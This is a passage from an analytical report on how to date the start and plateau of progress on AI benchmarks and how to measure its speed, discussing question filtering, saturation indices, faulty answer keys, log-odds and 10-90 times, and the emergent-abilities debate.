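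Phang and colleagues also found that filtering lowered the score of the model used as the filter more than the scores of other models, and that the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. A new model may therefore set a record partly because it wasn't used in the filtering. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 13.4%, while o1, which was, scored 7.8%. The filtering is probably not the main reason for this gap, because it should have lowered o1's score in every subject, but o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and behind in chemistry and the humanities.

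A less strict filter allows a higher starting score. *ARCH-B* (2026), which introduces a test with images, ran four models on 2,200 candidate questions and kept for human review the 1,013 that at most half of the models got right. Its counts imply that the four models averaged about 36% on those 1,013 questions. Because of the filter, that average could not have exceeded 50%, however good the models were.

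Strict filters also tend to collect faulty questions, since no model can reliably match a wrong answer key. *MMGist* (2026) reports that 12 models all failed the same 695 questions in a pool of 23,250 about images, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective. Filtering can thus lower the highest achievable score as well as the first score.

Ideally, authors would keep a random sample of their questions from before the filter and publish scores on both sets. Without such a sample, one can exclude the models used for filtering from the frontier. This removes the most direct bias but not the effect of dropping the easier questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a score may barely change, despite real progress, if a test has few questions in the range where a model improved. A filtered test therefore misses much of the progress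 made before the filter.

### Starts that predate the data

Sometimes models became competent before anyone tested them. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace could establish only that they reached beginner level before 1987. Since the first Go program dates from 1968, going from beginner to top human level took between 30 and 49 years. Developers of poker programs tested them almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so it is also hard to find out when the programs passed beginner level.

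With language models, this usually happens because the first published scores on a new benchmark cover only recent systems. Suppose a benchmark comes out in January 2025 with a best score of 45%, and the frontier reaches 90% a year later. The published scores show a very fast rise. But if someone then runs older models and finds that the frontier passed 10% in July 2023, the rise from 10% to 90% took 30 months.

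An evaluator can repair such a history by running successively older models, with the same questions and marking rules, until one falls below the bar. The start lies between that model's release and the release of the next model to clear the bar. Epoch AI runs its benchmarks on older and smaller models as well as recent ones to study trends.

The repair has limits. Companies withdraw old models, and some of those that remain can't accept long questions or follow the required answer format. A model trained before the benchmark came out can't have seen its questions, but a later one may have, so part of the measured rise could come from memorization. Older models used to filter the questions will also score too low on the filtered test, which makes the start appear later than it was.

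### A workable definition

A good definition of the start needs a threshold, a margin of error and a confirmation rule. One reasonable definition sets the start at the date of the first system whose entire 95% interval lies above a rescaled score of 10%, provided that a later result also exceeds 10%. The later result can come from a repeat run by another evaluator or from a different system.

The table gives the scores this requires, using Wilson intervals and a ceiling of 100%. The ARC-AGI-2 figures are for the semi-private tasks and treat each task as either right or wrong.

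| Test | Questions | Floor | 10% bar | Score needed to clear the bar with its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 25% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | about 0% | 10% | 15.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | at most 4.8% | 14.3% | 15.7% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini would miss this standard and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 21.6%, would meet it.

The margin makes false starts rare but delays real ones, especially on short tests. On GPQA Diamond, a model needs a rescaled score of about 19% before evaluators can be confident that it has passed 10%. Under the confirmation rule, nobody can announce a start on the day it happens, and a capable system that no one retests may never count. The definition also ignores progress below 10%, which may have taken years. If the earliest available model already passes the threshold, evaluators can report only that the start came before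 that model's release.

Because the 10% threshold is arbitrary, repeating the calculation with thresholds of 5% and 20% is worthwhile. The choice of threshold hardly matters if the start date moves by a few weeks, but if it moves by a year, any rate based on it should be reported with the full range of dates.

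## Defining the end: the plateau

A rate of progress needs an end date as well as a start date, so that the months after the frontier score stops rising don't lower the average. The end could be the date when the frontier reaches a fixed score such as 90%, when it reaches human level, when it has gone a set period without a significant gain, or when the benchmark no longer separates the top models. These dates can be years apart on the same benchmark.

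### Four ways to date the end

A fixed score is the easiest endpoint to date. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Lee reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Going by these OpenAI models alone, a 90% threshold would put MMLU's endpoint in 2025. But a threshold is useful only if it is below the benchmark's real ceiling. Models would probably never reach a 95% threshold on MMLU, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

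Human level marks the point when models overtook people, which usually comes before scores plateau. Experts average 65% or 70% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the source, but the best score collected by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, was 87.7%. The best scores therefore kept rising by at least 17.7 points after they passed the experts' average. Akhtar and colleagues reject human level as a definition of the plateau for this reason, and because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

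Another option is to end the period when gains stop. A rule might place the plateau at the last record that no later system beats by more than measurement error within 12 months. Whether a gain exceeds measurement error then depends on the number of questions in the test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes as a slowdown. That gain is 2.3 standard errors of the difference, so it counts as progress under this rule. On a test of 198 questions, the same six-point gain would be only 1.4 standard errors and would not count.

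The rule should compare each new score with the score at the start of the period, because comparing each record only with the previous one could miss a ten-point rise that came in five steps of two points. Even then, the rule can declare a plateau too early. On ARC-AGI-1, the best score rose slowly from about 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, and then rose quickly. A 12-month rule could have declared a plateau during the slow period, when most of the score range remained.

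METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but its error band widens as models approach the limit of its tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. With bands that wide, a rule that requires statistically significant gains would indicate a plateau even if models were improving quickly.

Akhtar and colleagues adopt the last definition. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the ceiling, and stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but score far below it.

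### The saturation index

To measure how tightly the top models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index between 0 and 1:

1. Take the five highest scores on the benchmark. Call the highest s₁ and the fifth s₅.
2. Replace the number of questions n with an effective number, n_eff = n^0.5, which is its square root.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference: SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ).
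4. Divide the gap by this error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. The index is exp(−R²).

If all five models have the same score, R is zero and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

Suppose the best model on a 198-question test scores 94% and the fifth scores 92%. The effective number of questions is √198, or about 14.1. The standard error is √((0.0564 + 0.0736) / 14.1) = 0.096, or 9.6 points. R is 0.02 / 0.096 = 0.21, and the index is exp(−0.043), or about 0.96. With all 198 questions in the formula, the same scores give a standard error of 2.6 points, an R of 0.78 and an index of about 0.54, which counts as only moderately saturated.

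Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest tests would have tiny errors and almost never count as saturated. However, using the square root makes the formula's "standard error" overstate the test's sampling error, by a factor of nearly four in the example.

Using the full n also has a problem: many benchmarks whose top models are statistically indistinguishable, including the one in the example, would fall short of "high" saturation. Two scores differ significantly at the 95% level when R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an index of 0.02. The cutoff for "high" saturation is an index of 0.7, which requires R to be below 0.6.

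The formula does not test whether scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. The table applies the formula to four pairs of scores on a 198-question test. The pair in the second row comes from the study's GPQA Diamond data, and the others are invented.

| Highest score | Fifth score | Index with n_eff = √198 | Index with all 198 questions |
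|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 92% | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 87.7% | 82.9% | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 52% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.93 | 0.36 |

Top scores of 52% and 50% give a higher saturation index than 94% and 92%, because the standard error is largest in the middle of the scale. A new benchmark on which no model scores above 5% can have "very high" saturation on the day it appears.

Distinguishing saturation from stagnation requires a separate estimate of the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 in the study, but its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation of the models rather than completion of the task. Stagnation can end, as it did on ARC-AGI-1 after a breakthrough in method, according to slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026) that share the paper's title.

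The index also depends as much on the fifth-best model as on the best one. It rises when other models close the gap to a leader whose score hasn't changed, and falls when a new leader widens the gap. A date based on the index therefore partly reflects when competitors caught up, which may be long after the top score stopped rising.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew candidates mainly from 61 reports that large AI developers published between 2022 and 2025, and 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top scores. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Because the index ignores the ceiling, the 29 include some stagnated benchmarks, such as LiveBench.

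In the study, 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The study compares different benchmarks at one time rather than following each one through its life, so it can't show how long saturation takes. Its selection rules may also hide part of the effect of age. A benchmark drawn from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and every benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard. An old test that everyone abandoned once it saturated could fail both requirements.

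The study found that keeping the questions private made no meaningful difference to saturation, but it included only four private benchmarks. If two of the four had been saturated, the 95% interval for the underlying share would run from about 15% to 85%, so private questions could help a lot or not at all. The study also found no meaningful difference between answer formats, and that comparison used more data, with 28 benchmarks that use fixed options and 31 that use open answers.

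The labels depend heavily on the settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five possible bands. Only 23% did when they ignored test size, and 18% when they used the full number of questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The index is 0.92 with the default settings but 0.14 with the full number of questions, which would put one of the most thoroughly solved tests in the study in the "low" band.

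The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. A stable order is enough to judge which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but not to date a plateau, because the date depends on when the index crosses a fixed value.

Larger tests had lower saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests partly for that reason. Some of this correlation comes from the formula, which gives larger tests a lower index even when the scores are the same. With top scores of 94% and 92%, the index is 0.96 ("very high") for 198 questions and 0.69 (just below "high") for 14,000. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that size delays a plateau in the frontier score. The advice is still sound, because larger tests measure small differences more precisely.

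The data also contain at least one error in test size. The appendix lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198, which lowers its index from 0.88 to 0.80 but leaves its band unchanged.

Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. This is no longer true of at least the first version, ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had verified scores on it of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

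Other researchers have applied the index to seven writing benchmarks in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). Results for writing need particular care because the standard error in the formula suits tests that average right and wrong answers, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from a judge need a different estimate.

### Ceilings set by faulty questions

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a paper on finding invalid benchmark questions, lists causes including ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, and improper grading. Near the end of a benchmark's history, such faults can account for most of models' remaining failures.

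FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems. The hardest, in Tier 4, can take a specialist days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, released on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) had errors.

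If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score before the corrections was 62% in Tier 4 (31 of 50) and 57% in Tiers 1 to 3 (172 of 300). These figures are probably too low, since models may have been able to pass some of the problems before they were corrected. Still, if the best models' scores had stayed at 60% on the old Tier 4, progress would have appeared to stall, even though the models might have been solving nearly every solvable problem.

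The correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements. Joining old scores to new ones would therefore create a jump in June 2026 caused by the corrected questions. Epoch AI also reported corrected scores for some earlier models, which avoids this problem for those models. Corrections can also change rankings substantially. *Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after a revision.

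For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with another name would fail. Others checked for features that the description left out.

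That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, which implies a ceiling of 83.6%. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. A model could still score above 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen related material in training.

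The ceiling of GPQA Diamond is less certain. One of GPQA's creators explains on the NYU website that expert checkers agreed with the question writers on 65% of the questions collected. In a quarter of the disagreements, the checkers admitted their own mistake, which raises agreement to 74%. For Diamond, the creators kept only questions that both checkers answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Since two people can agree for the wrong reasons, he puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and guesses that it is near the top of that range.

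Other evidence also suggests the share is high. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched for questions on which weaker models guess and stronger models agree on an answer that differs from the key. It found six among the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. If all six keys were wrong, the ceiling on the 165 questions would be about 96%. But the six may be good questions with tempting wrong options, which GPQA's writers tried to include. The method can also miss faulty questions on which models don't agree.

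*Humanity's Last Hallucination*, a preprint by an independent researcher, claims that at least 26% of GPQA's questions are wrong. If that were true of Diamond, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score 74%. To reach the 87.7% in Akhtar and colleagues' data, it would also have to match the wrong key on more than half of the faulty questions. GPQA's creator points out that models can learn to predict question writers' mistakes, so this is possible, but it seems unlikely on such a scale. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a second-hand summary of an audit of GPQA and two other tests, is more plausible. It reports that top models' scores rose from an apparent limit of 92–93% to about 98% on cleaned questions. Without the underlying audit, it is only weak support for a ceiling in the low 90s.

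FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for searching scientific literature, used a research agent and independent experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

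The exam's developers later did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%. The implied ceiling for these subjects is about 71% using FutureHouse's figure and 82% using the developers'. If the answers that depend on interpretation are also unusable, the ceiling could be as low as 50%. These figures do not apply to the whole exam, which includes a lot of mathematics.

### How a wrong ceiling misdates the plateau

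If the end is a rescaled score of 90%, the raw score needed to reach it depends on the ceiling. The table is based on the assumption that no model can pass a faulty question, and it does not account for the small chance floor on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Test | Share of faulty questions | Implied ceiling | Raw score at 90% of the range | Same bar with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 6.5% | 93.5% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
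| SWE-bench Verified | 16.4% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 90% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, before correction | 38% | 62% | 55.8% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0% to 26% | 74% to 100% | 69% to 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 18% or 29% | 82% or 71% | 74% or 64% | 90% |

Measured against its audited ceiling, SWE-bench Verified ended just after the frontier reached 74.9%. With a ceiling of 100%, it was still unfinished six months later, when the frontier was at 80.9%. On MMLU, GPT-4 just missed the lower bar in 2023 and GPT-4o cleared it in 2024, but GPT-4.1 was still below the higher bar in 2025. Assuming a ceiling of 100% makes progress on both benchmarks look slower than it was, because it adds months when most of the remaining points were out of reach.

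An assumed ceiling that is too low is easier to notice than one that is too high. If the ceiling of GPQA Diamond were assumed to be 74%, a score of 87.7% would have a rescaled value of 128%, which would be a clear reason to doubt the ceiling. When the assumed ceiling is too high, the only sign is that the best scores level off, which is also what happens when models stop improving. A plateau well below 100% is therefore a reason to check the questions that every top model fails before concluding that the models have stopped improving.

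The most practical end date for timing progress is the first date on which the frontier reaches 90% of the audited range, confirmed by a later result. Unlike a plateau rule, this rule doesn't require a year of waiting or depend on how quickly competitors catch up. If the ceiling is uncertain, calculating a date for each plausible ceiling shows how much the end date depends on it.

The strict margin suggested for the start of a history works badly here. With a ceiling of 100%, requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above the bar would mean a model had to answer 191 of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond correctly. Eight unusable questions would be enough to make that impossible, however capable the model. The 90% date also doesn't establish saturation, which needs a separate check that the top models are statistically indistinguishable.

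### Benchmarks that have not reached a plateau

A benchmark whose frontier is still rising gives only a lower bound on how long the rise will take. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025 with a best score of 13.4%, and Lee gives the leading score in April 2026 as 44.7%. These scores show that the rise takes more than a year, but not whether it will take two years or five. Extrapolating them to 90% would assume the duration we are trying to measure.

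Leaving unfinished benchmarks out of an average biases it towards fast ones. Suppose five benchmarks start on the same day and would take 12, 18, 24, 48 and 60 months to finish. Their true average is 32.4 months. After 30 months, an analyst sees three finished benchmarks, with an average of 18 months. Treating the other two as finished at 30 months raises the average only to 22.8 months. The median is already correct at 24 months, because more than half of the benchmarks have finished and the rest must take longer.

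When benchmarks start at different times, the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, makes use of the unfinished ones. Suppose three benchmarks finished after 10, 14 and 20 months, and three others are still rising after 8, 16 and 30 months. The finished ones average 14.7 months. To estimate the median for all six, one counts how many were still under observation each time a benchmark finished:

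- At 10 months, one of five finished, which leaves 4/5, or 80%, unfinished.
- At 14 months, one of four finished, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At 20 months, one of two finished, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The estimated share of benchmarks that have not yet plateaued first falls below half at 20 months, so the median time to plateau is estimated at 20 months. The benchmark that has been rising for only 8 months is not included in the first count, at 10 months, because nobody knows whether it will have plateaued by then. The method assumes that benchmarks with short histories will behave like the others. This may be false for AI, because new benchmarks are often built to be harder than those models have just mastered. The estimate is also very uncertain because it uses only six benchmarks.

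Some benchmark histories end because developers stop publishing scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported results on MMLU or MATH-500. Scores on both tests are near the maximum, but the paper warns that a developer may also omit a benchmark because of cost or because the result doesn't suit its marketing. The date of the last published score therefore can't be used as the date of the plateau. If the best scores had not reached the chosen end point by then, the history remains incomplete unless someone runs newer models on the same questions.

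This bias can distort a comparison between two groups of tests. If most science tests have finished and most reasoning tests are still rising, an average over finished tests includes most of the science tests but only the fastest reasoning tests. A fairer comparison can measure the time each test took to cross a range that all the tests have already covered, such as rescaled scores from 10% to 40%, but this leaves out the upper part of the curve, where slow and fast tests may differ most.

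## Units of speed: points, errors, odds and 10-90 times

The measured rate of progress on a benchmark depends on the unit used for the change in score, even when the start and end dates are fixed. Suppose the frontier score rises from s₁ to s₂ in T years on a test with chance floor c and ceiling u. There are four common ways to express this rise as a rate.

- **Percentage points a year** is (s₂ − s₁) / T. Every right answer counts the same, whether it is the first or the last.
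- **Share of the remaining errors removed a year** is 1 − ((u − s₂) / (u − s₁))^(1/T). The remaining errors are the gap to the ceiling, so going from 40% errors to 20% is the same progress as going from 4% to 2%.
- **Log-odds a year** is the change in ln((s − c) / (u − s)), divided by T. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the fraction inside the logarithm is the number of right answers per wrong answer. Two steps are equal if they multiply that number by the same factor.
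- **10-90 time** is the number of years from a rescaled score of 10% to one of 90%. Two benchmarks progress equally fast if they take equally long to cross this range, whatever happens in between.

The first three units can give very different values to the same step. The table uses a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Rise in score | Points | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 | 2% | 1.12 |
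| 10% to 20% | 10 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 18% | 0.40 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 50% | 0.81 |
| 97% to 99% | 2 | 67% | 1.12 |

A rise from 1% to 3% is a fifth as large in percentage points as a rise from 45% to 55%, but nearly three times as large in log-odds.

### The logistic curve

The log-odds unit and the 10-90 time are closely related if the frontier follows a logistic curve:

s(t) = c + (u − c) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

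Here t₀ is the date on which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k is the rate. If r is the rescaled score, the formula rearranges to ln(r / (1 − r)) = k(t − t₀). The log-odds therefore rise by k every year.

The slope in points does change. Differentiating gives dr/dt = k × r(1 − r), which is largest at r = ½. The slope there is k/4 on the rescaled score and (u − c)k/4 in raw points. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 100%, a free-answer test rises by at most 25 points a year and a four-option test by at most 18.75, because guessing alone would score about 25% on the latter.

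The odds, r / (1 − r), are 1/9 at a rescaled score of 10% and 9 at 90%. They grow by a factor of 81 between those scores, so the log-odds rise by ln(81), or about 4.39. If the log-odds rise by k a year, the 10-90 time is ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same kind of curve with ability in place of time, so on a single benchmark its ability scale is simply the log-odds of the score. (Whether equal steps in log-odds are equal gains in ability is a separate question.)

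### GPQA from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA and GPT-5.2 scored 92%. OpenAI released the two models in March 2023 and December 2025, which are 2.75 years apart. With a ceiling of 100%, the four units give the following:

- In points, the rise is 53 / 2.75, or about 19 a year.
- The errors fell from 61% to 8%. The share removed a year is 1 − (8/61)^(1/2.75), or about 52%, which means that errors halved roughly every 11 months.
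- The log-odds of the raw scores rose from ln(39/61) = −0.45 to ln(92/8) = 2.44, or about 1.05 a year. The implied 10-90 time is 4.39 / 1.05, or about 4.2 years.
- After correction for guessing, the scores are 18.7% and 89.3%. Their log-odds rose from −1.47 to 2.13, or about 1.31 a year, and the implied 10-90 time is about 3.4 years.

The corrected figures are better. The 4.2 years include a climb from 10% to 25% that no model has to make, because random guessing already scores 25%. The error figure doesn't need this correction because its formula doesn't include the guessing floor.

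If both scores come from the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, sampling error alone puts the first rate between about 16 and 22 points a year. The corrected log-odds rate could be between 1.0 and 1.6 a year, so the implied 10-90 time could be under three years or over four. The rate also depends on the dates used. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes the same rise as taking two years, counted from GPQA's publication in November 2023, which would make the rate 26.5 points a year.

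### Two points cannot show the shape of the curve

Both 10-90 times for GPQA assume a logistic curve, but two scores aren't enough to test that assumption. A straight line would also pass exactly through both scores, as would a Gompertz curve, which is a lopsided S that levels off more slowly than it takes off.

For GPQA, the choice of curve makes little difference because the two scores already span most of the range, leaving little to extrapolate. After correction for guessing, the straight line and the Gompertz curve both give a 10-90 time of about 3.1 years, close to the logistic curve's 3.4. The choice matters more on a benchmark that has only gone from 5% to 20% in a year, where the straight line gives 5.3 years, the Gompertz curve 5.0 and the logistic curve 2.8. A 10-90 time for a benchmark in its early stages may therefore depend more on the chosen curve than on the models.

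More data helps only slowly in identifying the shape of the curve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines to the frontier scores of five benchmarks. The paper compared the fits by AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). On GPQA Diamond, with eight frontier scores, the AIC was 16.7 for the logistic curve, 16.8 for the Gompertz curve and 29.6 for the straight line. The difference between the two S-curves is too small to favour either. Their advantage over the straight line is also uncertain, because the usual small-sample correction to AIC would remove most or all of it.

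Among his other benchmarks, the straight line fit clearly better on MATH (competition problems) and slightly better on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 104%, which no model can reach.

The same problem affects measures without a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted several models to METR's time horizons and found that one with S-shaped growth matched them most closely. But it tested the models on the same data it had fitted them to, and it acknowledges that its comparison with METR's exponential curve isn't rigorous, because its own model has more parameters. The closer fit therefore doesn't show that the S-shaped model would forecast better.

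### Where each unit breaks down

Yearly gains in points shrink near the top of the S-shaped curve. If GPQA continued along the corrected logistic curve, its score would rise by about 6 points in the year after GPT-5.2 and by under 2 in the year after that. In the curve's steepest year, with the same k, the score rose by about 24 points.

Log-odds have the opposite problem, because they grow without limit near the floor and the ceiling, where a handful of questions decides the score. Starting a history at 1% instead of 3% adds 1.1 to the total rise in log-odds, about as much as GPQA's raw scores gained in a year on the same scale. On a 100-question test, those starting scores differ by two right answers. A score of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, and if scores are corrected for chance, the log-odds of a score below the chance floor are undefined.

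One common fix adds half a question to both the right and wrong counts. A model that gets nothing right then has log-odds of −6.0 on a test of 198 questions and −8.5 on a test of 2,500. The starting value therefore depends on the length of the test, and the same rise from zero looks larger on a longer test. It is safer to measure from a score clearly above the floor, such as 10%.

The share of errors removed is small for early progress, even when the score rises many times over. A model that improves from 1% to 10% solves ten times as many tasks but removes only 9% of the errors. Near the top of the scale, this unit depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, because faulty questions may account for most of the remaining errors. The table repeats the GPQA calculation, corrected for guessing, with ceilings based on different estimates of how many questions are faulty.

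| Assumed ceiling | Points a year | Errors removed a year | Log-odds a year | Implied 10-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 52% | 1.31 | 3.4 years |
| 96% | 19 | 62% | 1.54 | 2.9 years |
| 93% | 19 | 77% | 2.02 | 2.2 years |

If the ceiling were 92%, the value from Krakauer's logistic fit, GPT-5.2 would have no errors left and its log-odds would be infinite. Only the rate in raw points doesn't depend on the ceiling.

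The 10-90 time ignores everything below 10% and above 90%, so it avoids the extremes. When the frontier has crossed both thresholds, one can calculate the time from the crossing dates without assuming any curve. This isn't possible with the two GPQA scores, because GPT-4 was already past the first threshold, a raw score of 32.5%, and GPT-5.2 was half a point short of the second, 92.5%.

### All-or-nothing scoring

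So far, the score has been an average over separate questions. Many newer benchmarks set tasks with several steps and give credit only if every step is right. If a task has L steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of full success is p^L. For ten steps:

| Success on each step | Full success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
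| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Suppose that p starts at 50% and rises by ten points a year. A score that gives credit for each step would also rise by ten points a year. The all-or-nothing score would take three years to reach 10.7%, then rise to 34.9% in the fourth year and 100% in the fifth. Someone who saw only the all-or-nothing score would probably conclude that something had changed in the fourth year.

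The effect on the 10-90 time is smaller than this suggests. If p itself follows a logistic curve from 0% to 100% with rate k, the all-or-nothing score on ten-step tasks reaches 10% about 3.5/k years later than p does. It then takes 3.2/k years to get to 90%, compared with 4.39/k for p. At GPQA's rate of 1.31, this means starting 2.7 years later and finishing the rise in 2.4 years instead of 3.4. All-or-nothing scoring thus moves the start a lot and shortens the rise by about a quarter. (With more steps, the curve approaches a Gompertz curve, and the 10-90 time never falls below about 3.1/k.)

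A pass mark has a similar but milder effect. On FrontierScience Research, where an answer needs 7 points out of 10 to pass, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied at 25%, though one may have earned more points on its failed answers. Wang and colleagues note that the same marking scheme could also produce an average number of points.

### The dispute over apparent jumps

Researchers first argued about this effect in relation to models' size, not their release dates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, on which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable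 numbers inside a network) scored 1%, 8% and 80%.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps can come from the scoring rule. It explains them with the p^L formula, where L is the number of tokens (digits or pieces of words) in the answer. If each answer in the addition test has three digits and errors are independent, the three models got 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right. The steps in size are also unequal, since the second model is about twice as big as the first and the third is more than 13 times as big as the second. On these assumptions, the jump disappears, because accuracy on single digits rose by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 13 between the last two.

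Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family. Performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with model size when they counted how many tokens of each answer needed correction instead of requiring an exact match. When they kept exact match but used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, though that share would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those rules anyway. They also produced a jump in an image classifier's score by giving credit only when it labelled several images in a row correctly.

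"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that errors on different tokens aren't really independent. It claims only that some reported emergent abilities come from how the results were analyzed, not that such abilities are impossible.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic that way, but it weakens the original argument less, which requires only that the models' output was improving before whole answers were correct.

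Berti and colleagues also point to tasks on which Wei and colleagues found jumps despite partial credit, including translation from French to English. Jacob Steinhardt reported a jump in such translation under BLEU, a score based on matching sequences of words. But BLEU isn't smooth. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, a translation can score zero if it shares no run of four words with the reference, so a jump in BLEU may have the same cause as a jump in exact matches.

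Stronger replies use measures that change continuously. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam. It recorded whether each model chose the right option and the probability the model gave that option. Both measures stayed flat until the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved quickly. The p^L formula can't easily explain this result, because a multiple-choice question requires selecting only one answer.

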